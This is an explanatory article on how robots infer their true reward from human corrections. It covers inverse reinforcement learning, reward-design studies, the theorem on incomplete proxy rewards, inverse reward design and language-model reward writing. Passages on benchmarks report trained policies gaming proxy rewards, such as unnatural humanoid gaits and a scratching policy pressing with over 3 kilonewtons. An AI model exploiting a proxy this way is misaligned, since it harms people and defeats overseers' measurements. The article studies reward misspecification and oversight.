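# Recovering a robot's true reward from human corrections during deployment, and the limits of doing so

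## What is a robot's true reward, and what is a correction?

Learning from corrections is a branch of robotics that studies how a robot can infer what a person wants when the person interrupts its work. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, a 2017 conference paper by Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, gives a widely used example. A robot arm is moving someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. It carries the mug so high that the mug would break if it slipped, so the person pushes the arm down. What should the arm do once the person lets go?

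Answering that takes a little vocabulary. The path the arm plans to follow, the whole sequence of states from cabinet to table, is a *trajectory*. A *feature* is a measurable property of the arm's behaviour, such as the mug's average height or the time the trip takes, and a *weight* is a number for how much that feature counts. Together they make up a *reward function*, a rule that scores what the robot does and that the robot tries to maximise. The usual form is a weighted sum:

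R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is a trajectory, each Φ is the amount of one feature along it, and θ is the list of weights. A *policy* maps every situation to an action, so unlike a trajectory, it also covers what the arm does after something knocks it off its path.

Suppose the high path takes 5 seconds and carries the mug an average of 50 cm above the table, while the low path takes 6 seconds at an average of 10 cm. An engineer who thought only about speed wrote a rule that deducts one point per second. The high path scores −5 and the low path −6, so the arm correctly follows its rule by taking the high path. The person at the table would also deduct a tenth of a point for every centimetre of average height, which would give the high path −10 and the low path −7.

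The engineer's rule is a *proxy reward*, the reward function that someone wrote down. The *true reward* is the rule that would capture what people want. The arm has no direct access to the true reward, so its only evidence is what people do and say, including the push.

### Yielding to a push, and learning from it

For most of the history of robots that share space with people, the push taught the arm nothing. The dominant method dates from 1985, when the engineer Neville Hogan, in *Impedance Control*, argued that controlling a robot's position alone, or its force alone, is inadequate once the robot touches its surroundings. The designer should also control how the robot moves in response to force. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a longer journal account of the mug work, describe the result as a spring and damper centred on the planned path.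 In their simplified version the motors apply

u = K(q_plan − q) + B(q̇_plan − q̇)

where q is the arm's current joint position, q_plan the planned one, the dotted terms are the matching speeds, K is the stiffness of the spring and B the strength of the damping. The person can push the mug down, and the arm gives way, pulling back harder the further it strays. When the person lets go, the arm climbs back to the height it had planned. This is safe, and the person has to keep pushing until the trip is over.

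The arm can also freeze, go slack, or re-time its motion. Losey and colleagues point out that all of these reactions leave the objective fixed, which amounts to assuming that the original plan was right and the person's push was a disturbance. But people usually push a robot arm for a reason, so the reward function that produced the plan was probably wrong somewhere. The arm can revise the reward function's weights by comparing the features of the pushed path with those of the planned one, then replan and carry the mug low for the rest of the trip.

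The learning arm keeps its spring and damper so that it can give way safely, and it still tracks a planned path, but the plan now changes. If the correction is stored as a new weight on height in the reward function, and not just as a bend in one stretch of one path, the arm will also move low over a second table that nobody has corrected it near.

### Inferring a reward from what people do

The methods for this revision came from an older problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function and a computer searches for a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would score well. The behaviour is traditionally a set of *demonstrations*, which are complete examples of the task performed by a person. The person might hold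 the robot's slack arm and guide it from cabinet to table.

Early work in this field assumed that the demonstrator performs the task optimally, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022). Each demonstration then yields a set of inequalities, because the demonstrated path must score at least as well as every alternative. In the mug example, suppose w is the unknown penalty per centimetre. If a person guides the arm along the low path, then −6 − 10w must be at least −5 − 50w, so w is at least 0.025. This rules out the engineer's value of zero but doesn't determine the person's actual value of 0.1, since every penalty above 0.025 fits equally well.

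The assumption of a perfect demonstrator is also brittle. One clumsy movement produces a false inequality, and the method then excludes the true reward for good. So the field moved to the *noisily rational model*, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones but can choose any of them:

P(action | θ) = exp(β × R(action; θ)) / Σ exp(β × R(option; θ))

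The sum runs over all the options the person had. In a task of many steps, R(action; θ) is the total reward obtainable after taking the action, which a *value function* estimates. β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the modelled person picks at random, and as β grows without limit the person approaches always picking the best option. A formula like this, which gives the probability of each human action for each possible true reward, is called an *observation model*.

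Bayes' rule turns it round. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate θ, observes an action, and computes

P(θ | action) = P(action | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(action | θ′) × P(θ′)

so that candidates which made the action likely gain probability at the expense of the others.

Suppose the arm starts with a 50% probability on each of two candidate rules: the person's, which penalises height, and the engineer's, which ignores it. We treat the push as a choice of the low path over the high one. The low path scores 3 points more than the high path under the person's rule and 1 point less under the engineer's.

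| β | Chance of choosing the low path if height matters | Chance if height does not matter | Robot's probability that height matters, after one push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 48% | 55% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 78% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The top row is equivalent to the impedance-controlled arm. Losey and colleagues observe that treating pushes as random disturbances means giving every push the same probability under every θ, so Bayes' rule leaves the arm's beliefs unchanged. With β at 1, one push brings the arm's confidence to 78%, and a second independent push of the same kind would raise it to 93%. With β at 5, a single push makes the arm nearly certain.

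The last row is worrying because the person may not care about height and may have merely bumped the arm. In that case, a robot that assumes β = 5 is now 99.3% sure of the wrong reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when someone makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person always chooses optimally, the true reward stays among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. In their simulated grid worlds, guessing β too high seriously damaged the inferred reward and guessing too low did much less damage, so they advise erring on the low side.

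### One hidden objective, many kinds of evidence

Bayes' rule doesn't require the action to be a demonstration. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, an overview of her group's work, the roboticist Anca Dragan (2017) extended this to several other kinds of human input. She objected that robots of the time took their reward function as given, even though a person had written it and people are terrible at specifying what they want. She proposed treating the desired reward as a hidden part of the person's state, so that physical corrections, comparisons between two motions and orders given to the robot become "observations about the actual desired reward". The written reward function is also such an observation, and a method called inverse reward design treats it as evidence of what its author meant.

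Each of these needs its own observation model, and the model can be wrong in ways that noise does not account for. People behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. In Dragan's comparison, a gymnastics coach does not demonstrate a move the way she would perform it at the Olympics. A robot that treats a teacher's exaggeration as an expert's best effort will infer the wrong reward weights.

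*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gave the proposal a common mathematical form. It treats each signal as a choice, specifying which options the person had and which robot trajectory each option corresponds to. The robot can then use the noisily rational model to infer the reward from the person's choice. The paper also shows that some signals reveal more about the reward than others, using the example of a robot crossing a small grid to a goal with a rug in the way.

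A demonstration is the most informative signal in that example. The person could have taken any path, so by walking around the rug to the goal, they show that the rug is bad and the goal is good. The demonstration doesn't show which they would choose if they couldn't both avoid the rug and reach the goal.

A *correction*, the changed motion that a person supplies partway through, gives the same information about the rug but none about the goal. This is because the method bends the robot's planned path at the point of contact while holding both ends in place, so every possible correction ends at the same destination. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) treats a correction as a local preference, meaning that the person prefers the new motion to the one it replaced. The new motion may be only an acceptable recovery, not ideal behaviour.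 For example, someone who pushes the mug down by 20 cm may have wanted to move it 40 cm.

They also distinguish the correction from the *intervention*, the act of stepping in. The timing of an intervention is evidence that the robot's behaviour had become bad enough to justify the effort, but it does not identify which feature was at fault.

A stop order gives the robot even less information. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice between letting the plan run and having the robot stand still from that moment on, so the robot learns that standing still was better but not what it should have done instead. The robot can learn a little more if the person could see the whole plan in advance. Ghosal and colleagues model that case as a choice among all possible stopping times, so the part of the plan the person let run is informative too.

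Spoken corrections leave different things unclear from physical ones. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), whose system *QuickLAP* combines pushes with spoken comments, give the example of a driver who nudges the wheel of a semi-autonomous car near some roadworks. The nudge shows exactly how far to move but not why: the driver might be avoiding the cones, changing lanes, or even trying to stay near the puddles. "Stay far from the cones!" identifies the feature that matters but not the distance. "Stay away!" doesn't identify even the feature if a puddle and a cone are both nearby. A robot can also go wrong by taking an instruction too literally, for example by never moving when told "Do not go into the water". To see why that is the wrong response, Jeon and colleagues note, the robot has to consider that a person who wanted it to keep still would have said so.

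### What "true reward" takes for granted

The models above assume that there is a θ to find, meaning that the person has fixed preferences that a single score can express. Abi Nader and colleagues explicitly assume that preferences are stable within each episode. Losey and colleagues hold θ constant during the task, but grant that objectives differ between users and can change from day to day. The question did not arise in the first mug experiments. Bajcsy and colleagues had no access to their ten participants' private preferences, so they chose the "true objective" themselves and showed the participants the motion they were supposed to want.

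*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes this assumption. A score added up moment by moment cannot easily express a preference that spans time, such as wanting a promise kept, unless the description of each moment includes the relevant history. A single number also forces a ranking on every pair of options, and people sometimes have none. Someone choosing between political freedom with a risk of poverty and material security without political freedom may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent. The paper argues that people often construct preferences from their reasons and values when a choice comes up, so there may be no finished list for a robot to uncover. It accepts that learning a reward suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Carrying a mug is surely such a task, but running a household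 for ten years probably isn't.

Change over time raises a harder problem because it makes corrections ambiguous. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who for her health asks an assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The second instruction could be a correction or the lapse she warned about. In the paper's formal model, a person has a different reward function in each state of mind, and in some cases no policy is best under all of them.

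They also doubt that anyone could learn a person's true reward even if it exists. Removing the errors from human feedback would require a correct model of human error, which nobody has. Another method would be to ask people when they are fully informed and perfectly calm, but those conditions do not occur. This matters little in practice for the mug, since the robot only needs to learn to keep it low. It does mean that "true reward" is best treated as a modelling device, useful to the extent that the person's wishes stay the same during the task.

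It may also be unclear whose reward the robot should recover. The engineer who wrote the arm's proxy and the person who pushes the arm may want different things, and a robot that adapts to the person takes control away from the engineer. Jeon and colleagues think that may be desirable in a home robot but not in an autonomous car, where designers might need to set some constraints that the passenger can't change. Most systems have more than two interested parties, and Jeon and colleagues say that how to combine their preferences ethically is an open problem.

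## Why not rewrite the reward by hand after each failure?

An engineer who hears that the arm carries mugs too high can add a height penalty to the reward function and send out the new version, without inferring the reward from corrections. Designers develop most reward functions this way. They write a first version, train the robot on it, watch its behaviour, and edit the reward when something looks wrong.

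He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe the cycle as a growing list of *environments*, meaning the particular settings in which the robot has to work, such as one road layout with its traffic. The designer starts with a few environments M₀ and picks weights w₀ that produce good behaviour in all of them. When the robot misbehaves somewhere new, she adds that environment to the list and picks again:

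M₀ → w₀ → M₁ → w₁ → …

At every stage the robot treats the latest weights as the true reward. If they are still wrong at release, the robot will act on the wrong reward in customers' environments.

### How experts do it

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had used trial and error on their most recent reward function. The study then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to solve a small game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it earns a point for each of 200 time steps on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

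Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward function made of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They could have copied the scoring rule, 1 when fed and 0 when hungry, because every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% wrote something more elaborate, and 53% finished with a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. 83% of the final rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

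Most participants chose rewards by ranking the four conditions from best to worst. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These sensible-looking values fail because a learning agent adds up its rewards over time. If it stands at the water and drinks, it collects 0.3 on almost every step. If it heads for food nine steps away, it has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way, after which it loses a point per step until it gets back to the water, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses the same kind of mistake mathematically. In its main example, even a small reward for an intermediate goal is enough to keep the optimal policy there permanently.

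Participants also discarded good rewards. They tried 4.1 each on average, and of the 22 who tried several and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier written a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 points over training with one of those algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues also trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and found that changing one setting of the learning algorithm produced an almost unrelated ranking, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean an identical order. So a robot may behave badly because of its training even when its reward is fine, and a designer who edits the reward in response can make it worse.

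This was one toy game and one hour of work. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. For nine of those ten, they could calculate how the reward scored two simple trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the trip with the crash the higher score.

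Even a reward that passes this test can be reckless. Suppose arriving is worth 100, crashing −50 and staying parked 0. A car that arrives with probability p, and otherwise crashes, expects

100p − 50(1 − p)

which is above zero once p exceeds one third. Maximising this reward would therefore put a car on the road that crashes on almost two trips in three. Knox and colleagues converted each reward's break-even point into kilometres per collision. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager would still be worth sending out. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, which it would be unfair to hold to real-world standards.) All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

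Designers have a reason to penalize crashes lightly at first, because a car that is still learning may respond to a heavy penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues recommend setting the true reward to reflect an acceptable level of risk and keeping any leniency in a separate, temporary term, so that the crash penalty rises to its full value as the driving improves. Booth and colleagues likewise advise writing two rewards, one to state the task and one to help the algorithm learn.

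### What a written reward is good for

Knox and colleagues found these faults by arithmetic, without putting a car on the road. An advantage of a written reward is that anyone with the formula can check whether the better of two trips scores higher, and the engineer can repeat the check after every edit. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric for this purpose, which measures how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. The result is only as reliable as the preferences the person reports. Engineers can also use such preferences to repair the reward.

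Rewriting the reward by hand also updates every robot at once, whereas a push corrects only the arm being pushed. The engineer can even add a measurement that the reward lacked, such as the mug's distance from a laptop.

Rewriting the reward after each failure removes the failures that people see, but leaves those nobody has run into yet. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards, and they suspect that trial and error had already caught them.

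### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that a reward function will always leave something out, just as an employment contract cannot cover every eventuality. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a theorem about how much damage these omissions can do.

In this model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and the true reward U rises with each of them. The proxy reward depends on only J < L of the attributes and rises with each of those. Resources are limited, so a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 prevents all the attributes from being high at once. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually and never stops increasing the proxy towards its maximum.

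One example is a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the designers use only the sum of the first two as a proxy reward. When all four values reach 5, the total has risen to 20. But the proxy can still increase, so the system continues until the first two values reach about 7.1 each and the others fall to their minimum of zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

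Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot converges to a state, every attribute the proxy reward omits ends at its minimum value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

The main theorem adds the condition that, for every level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, the robot eventually brings the true reward below u if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Compactness is both necessary and sufficient for this result.

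The set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. Removing a little of an omitted attribute frees resources to raise a rewarded one, which increases the proxy score. The new state must therefore lie outside the set, so it is worth less than u. A robot that pursues the highest proxy score will also end up in a state worth less than u. This holds for every u, so there is no level at which the loss has to stop.

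The trade can become very lopsided. Suppose there are two attributes, s units of each attribute are worth 1 − e^(−s), and gaining a unit of one means losing a unit of the other. If both start at zero and the robot shifts ten units to the rewarded attribute, it gains less than 1 point on that attribute and loses about 22,000 on the other.

These are strong assumptions. They require that the robot always gains reward from having more, that it has the power to keep getting more, and that the worst possible outcome is very bad. For the mug arm, the worst outcome is a broken mug. The theorem is a reason to worry about capable systems that run for a long time on a fixed reward, but it is little help in estimating how much harm a tabletop arm can do.

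Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is also not an argument against rewriting the reward. They next consider a person who can check the state of the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. These checks remove the guaranteed loss but don't yet guarantee a gain, because between two checks the robot might greatly reduce an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny improvement in the proxy. In that worst case, the person's best choice is to switch the robot off immediately.

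So they add the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the proxy. The person should then reward the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the true reward gained per unit of the limited resource. In the recommender example it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start that is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so rewarding the first two was the right choice. When all four attributes are at 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and the person should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy chosen this way improves the true reward within some neighbourhood of the current state. Repeated rewriting therefore keeps helping as long as the robot cannot leave that neighbourhood between two checks. If the robot can also keep the omitted attributes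 constant, rewriting can converge on the best possible state.

The guarantee requires a lot of the person, who must know what matters most at the moment and act before the robot's trade-off becomes harmful. Rewriting the reward after each failure is too late to meet that requirement. The delay may be acceptable when the robot might break a mug, but not when it might hit a pedestrian.

### The written reward as evidence

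*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) keeps the engineer's way of writing rewards but changes how the robot interprets them. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and later it meets lava. A reward that punished lava would have produced the same behaviour on her maps, so the reward she wrote is good evidence about dirt and grass but no evidence about lava.

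The method assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour *in the training environment*, as judged by the true reward. This is the noisily rational model again, with possible proxy rewards as the options:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w\*·φ̃)

Here w̃ is the list of weights Alice wrote, w\* the true weights and M̃ the training environment. φ̃ is the average amount of each feature in the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃, and w\*·φ̃ is the true reward of that behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives

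P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β × w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*)

where Z(w\*) adds up the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. Each of those requires the robot to work out a new plan, so the exact sum is out of reach. One approximation uses a random sample of alternative rewards. The other has the robot run Alice's reward on the training map, pretend that she demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times, and apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

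Suppose the true weight on lava is −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. The training maps contain no lava, so φ̃ is zero for that feature. Alice's reward is therefore equally likely under all three weights, and each weight keeps its probability of one third. The robot now finds a route across one lava cell that scores 2 points more than the detour, before counting the lava. With the lava counted, crossing scores 8 points less than the detour if the weight is −10, 2 more if it is 0, and 12 more if it is +10.

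The average is +2, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives into the lava. All its careful uncertainty has made no difference, because planning for the average is the same as planning with the average weight, which is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of [ min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ) ]

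The worst case for crossing is −8 and the detour scores 0, so the robot goes round.

They concede that the same caution would keep the robot away from a pot of gold, because it avoids anything unfamiliar, good or bad. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the remedy, an idea that *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) develops. Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome counts as zero reward. In the example above, that outcome is the detour. If it were staying in place, the robot would tend to stay put whenever it was very unsure.

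"Inverse Reward Design" used training maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass and test maps with 5% lava, and measured how often the robot touched lava. In the simple version, the robot had a lava sensor that the designer had had no reason to use. In the harder version, the robot saw each cell only as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The simulated designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain types, with values of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The paper's method kept the robot out of lava more reliably than taking the reward literally. Every method did worse when the robot first had to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it then labelled some lava as target.

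No human wrote a reward in these experiments. A reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, raised this and asked for a real-world problem with a reward obtained from a person. The later study by Booth and colleagues partly addresses this request. Their participants' rewards worked far more often in easy layouts than in hard ones, much as the method assumes. But the participants erred systematically by ranking conditions one at a time, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple error model leaves out systematic mistakes. For example, a robot using this method that was given the reward that makes an agent drink forever would conclude that its designer probably wanted it to drink.

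### Finding the failure before release

If a reward is only evidence about the environments behind it, the choice of those environments matters. He and Dragan have the robot choose them. After each design, the robot holds a probability distribution over true rewards, as above, and searches a large set of candidate environments for the one that should reduce its uncertainty the most. This is usually an environment where the remaining candidate rewards lead to different behaviour, such as a map with lava. The designer sees what her current reward does there and revises it, either for all environments so far or for the new one alone. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) compared these two approaches in a user experiment, and He and Dragan cite its finding that designing for one environment at a time is less of a burden.

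He and Dragan tested this method on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane, with a reward made of six features. With simulated designers, the method recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Crowding was a poor guide because even a fairly empty road, with only two other cars, could reveal a flaw: the current reward led to a crash there. Then 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution designed rewards over four rounds. Their rewards led to the fewest violations of seven driving rules, such as those against colliding or leaving the road, when the method had picked the environments. The method also found near misses that broke none of the seven rules but that the experts rated as bad driving.

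All of this happens in simulation, and the search can only propose environments that someone has put into the candidate set, so it won't propose one with lava if nobody thought to include it. He and Dragan say the method works best when the set includes every scenario the robot will meet after release.

### Letting a language model do the rewriting

Since about 2023, language models have done much of the work of writing and revising rewards. In systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward, a model reads a description of the task and writes a reward function as a short program. The system trains a simulated robot with that reward, and the model revises the program based on the results. *MLREF* (2026) refines this process by dividing the reward into modules that the model can add, delete or rewrite separately. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) criticises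 the earlier systems for often needing human feedback or extensive search, and splits the task into simple stages instead.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods under equal conditions. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight rewards, which led to success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. The paper reports that these systems typically score far higher on benchmarks than human-written rewards. Further rounds bring diminishing returns, probably because most of the reward programs are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped.

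The scores are less reassuring when compared with the robots' behaviour. Two of the researchers watched videos and judged whether the robots had done their tasks. Their judgements correlated well with the benchmark score on tabletop manipulation (0.78), but poorly on assistive care (0.36) and simulated humanoids (0.26). Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted a humanoid to hop along facing backwards, and it scored about as well. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored highly even though it at one point pressed on the simulated arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

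One response is to show the language model the behaviour as well as the score. In *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), a second model watches videos of each trained robot and describes what looks wrong, for example that a robot dog told to trot is pulling itself forward with its front legs and dragging the hind ones. The system keeps every attempt, so the search can return to an earlier reward when a revision makes things worse. Across seven simulated tasks, a video model rated how well the motion fitted the request at 4.14 out of 5 on average, against 3.56 for the best competing method. People preferred the new system's behaviour in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a more modest lead. The ratings also sometimes disagreed with the measurements. On a sideways crab-crawl, the system had the highest rating, but its foot contacts matched the gait only 48% of the time, against 65% for Text2Reward.

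Faster redesign helps, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee depends on how far the robot can go between two updates. But it doesn't remove the need to foresee situations, because a failure has to appear somewhere before anyone can respond to it. If a program tries ten thousand rewards on maps without lava, the weight on lava never affects the score, so the search provides no basis for choosing −10 over +10.

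Language models can foresee some failures because they have been trained on text about hazards such as lava. The system of Sadikoglu and colleagues lists ways the task might go wrong before it trains anything. It is unclear how far such lists can be trusted. Pressing too hard on a patient's arm is an ordinary failure, but a search for higher benchmark scores produced it anyway. A real patient would have tried to push the robot away long before the force reached that level.

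## How does a push change the robot's objective?

When someone pushes the mug down, the arm registers extra force at its joints for perhaps a second. Bajcsy and colleagues found a way to turn that force into new weights for the robot's objective quickly enough to change the rest of the same movement. They started with the best response a robot could make to a push, found that no robot could compute it in time, and simplified it until one could. Each simplification loses part of that best response, and some cause the robot to learn things nobody meant to teach it.

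### The ideal response

At each moment the motors apply torques u_R to the joints and the person's push adds torques u_H. The reward for that moment is

r = θ·φ − λ‖u_H‖²

where φ lists the feature values at that moment and θ·φ is their weighted sum. The second term subtracts points for the person's effort, so that the robot can't score well by leaving the work to them.

The person knows θ and the robot doesn't. That makes this a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden and the robot has to infer it from observations. The arm can measure its own position and speed, so the hidden part is θ, and the pushes are the observations. The noisily rational model connects the two:

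P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ))

Here x is the arm's position and speed. The value function Q is the total reward obtainable if the push and the motors act together now and the robot behaves perfectly afterwards.

A robot that solved this problem exactly would keep a probability for every possible θ and account for all of them when planning. It might even lower the mug slightly to see how the person reacts. But the state of a seven-joint arm takes 14 numbers, not counting the unknown weights, and the arm has to respond while the person's hand is still on it. Losey and colleagues cite a toy problem with only four state variables that recent solvers could not solve exactly within a second.

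### Getting an answer in time

Bajcsy and colleagues first let the robot plan as if it will know θ at the next time step. This approximation, called QMDP, splits the problem into two easier ones. The robot estimates θ from the pushes so far, then plans as if no more are coming. It has no reason to experiment, so it never moves just to gain information and learns only from the pushes that people happen to give it.

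The robot also keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a probability for each possible value, so it can't distinguish a weight that many pushes have confirmed from one that no push has affected. Other methods track this uncertainty.

Computing a full policy would also be too slow, so the robot plans one path from start to goal that maximises the estimated reward, and follows it using impedance control, which acts like a spring and damper. A policy would give the best action from wherever a push leaves the arm, whereas the spring only pulls the arm back towards the path. Losey and colleagues replan the whole path from the original start, even when the person has moved the arm elsewhere. If each new plan began at the arm's current position, the spring would never pull against the person's hand, and the person couldn't feel whether the arm still needed correcting.

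The observation model needs simplifying too, because evaluating Q for each candidate θ means solving a new planning problem. So the robot converts the push into an *intended trajectory*, a guess at the path the person would have liked:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

ξ_R is the planned path. U_H is the person's force at the moment of the push and zero at all other times, μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A sets how the bend spreads. If A did nothing, only the touched point would move and the path would have a spike in it. The researchers chose a matrix that ties each point to its neighbours.

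Suppose the path has a start, a goal and five evenly timed points between them. With the matrix Losey and colleagues used, a push that lowers the middle point by 15 cm lowers the points on either side of it by 10 cm and the outer two by 5 cm. The start and the goal stay where they are. (The 2017 paper used a different matrix, based on acceleration, which gives a smoother bend.)

To interpret a single push, the robot assumes that the person wants a smooth bend of this particular shape, that they want the same goal, and that a harder push means they want a bigger change. It also can't represent preferences about timing well. If someone holds the arm back because it is moving too fast near their face, a bend in the path doesn't capture that preference. Both papers list this as a limitation.

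With the intended path in hand, the observation model becomes

P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

where Φ again stands for the feature totals along a whole path. The person is likely to ask for a path that scores well and isn't too far from the current one. To get an actual probability, the robot would have to divide by a sum over every path the person could have asked for. Bajcsy and colleagues estimate that sum with *Laplace's method*, which replaces a difficult function by a bell curve around one point, in this case the planned path. The result is

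P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) ≈ exp(θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Under this shortcut, a θ with a larger height penalty always explains the push better, because the corrected path is lower than the planned one. A penalty of a million points per centimetre explains it better than a penalty of one. In the exact model it wouldn't, because a person who cared that much about height would have pushed the mug much further down.

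Something else therefore has to keep the estimate in check, and that is the prior, the robot's belief before any push. It is a bell curve around the initial weights θ₀ whose variance is α. If the pushes are independent pieces of evidence, the best estimate is the θ that maximises

Σ θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

with one term in the sum for each push. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + α Σ [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]. A new push adds one more term, so the robot only has to store its latest estimate and apply

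θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

The robot raises a feature's weight if the corrected path has more of that feature than the planned path, and lowers the weight if the corrected path has less. It then replans with the new weights and continues the task.

α began as the width of the prior and has become a learning rate. It also does the work of the rationality parameter β. The derivation fixes β at 1, and putting it back would simply multiply every step by β. So an engineer who picks a large α is in effect assuming that people push accurately.

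The robot also treats corrections as independent. It applies the rule at every time step while the person is touching it, so one long push counts as many separate corrections. The plan changes during the push, which should reduce the force the person needs, but a slow, hesitant push can still change the objective more than a quick one.

### One update by hand

Suppose the robot's two features are the total height of the mug, added up over the points of the path, and the length of the path. The current weights are (−0.1, −1.0), so the robot cares mostly about taking a short route. Its planned path has totals of (8, 5). The person pushes down, and the corrected path has totals of (5, 5.5): it is lower, and slightly longer because of the detour. With α = 0.1 the update is

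θ_new = (−0.1, −1.0) + 0.1 × [(5, 5.5) − (8, 5)]
= (−0.1, −1.0) + 0.1 × (−3, 0.5)
= (−0.4, −0.95)

| | Score of planned path | Score of corrected path |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights (−0.1, −1.0) | −5.8 | −6.0 |
| New weights (−0.4, −0.95) | −7.95 | −7.225 |

Before the push, the planned path was ahead by 0.2 points, and now the corrected path is ahead by 0.725. The swing of 0.925 is α times the squared size of the feature difference, 0.1 × (3² + 0.5²). It can never be negative, so an update always raises the corrected path's score relative to the planned one's, but not always enough to put it ahead. With α below about 0.02, the planned path would still have been ahead and the person would have had to push again.

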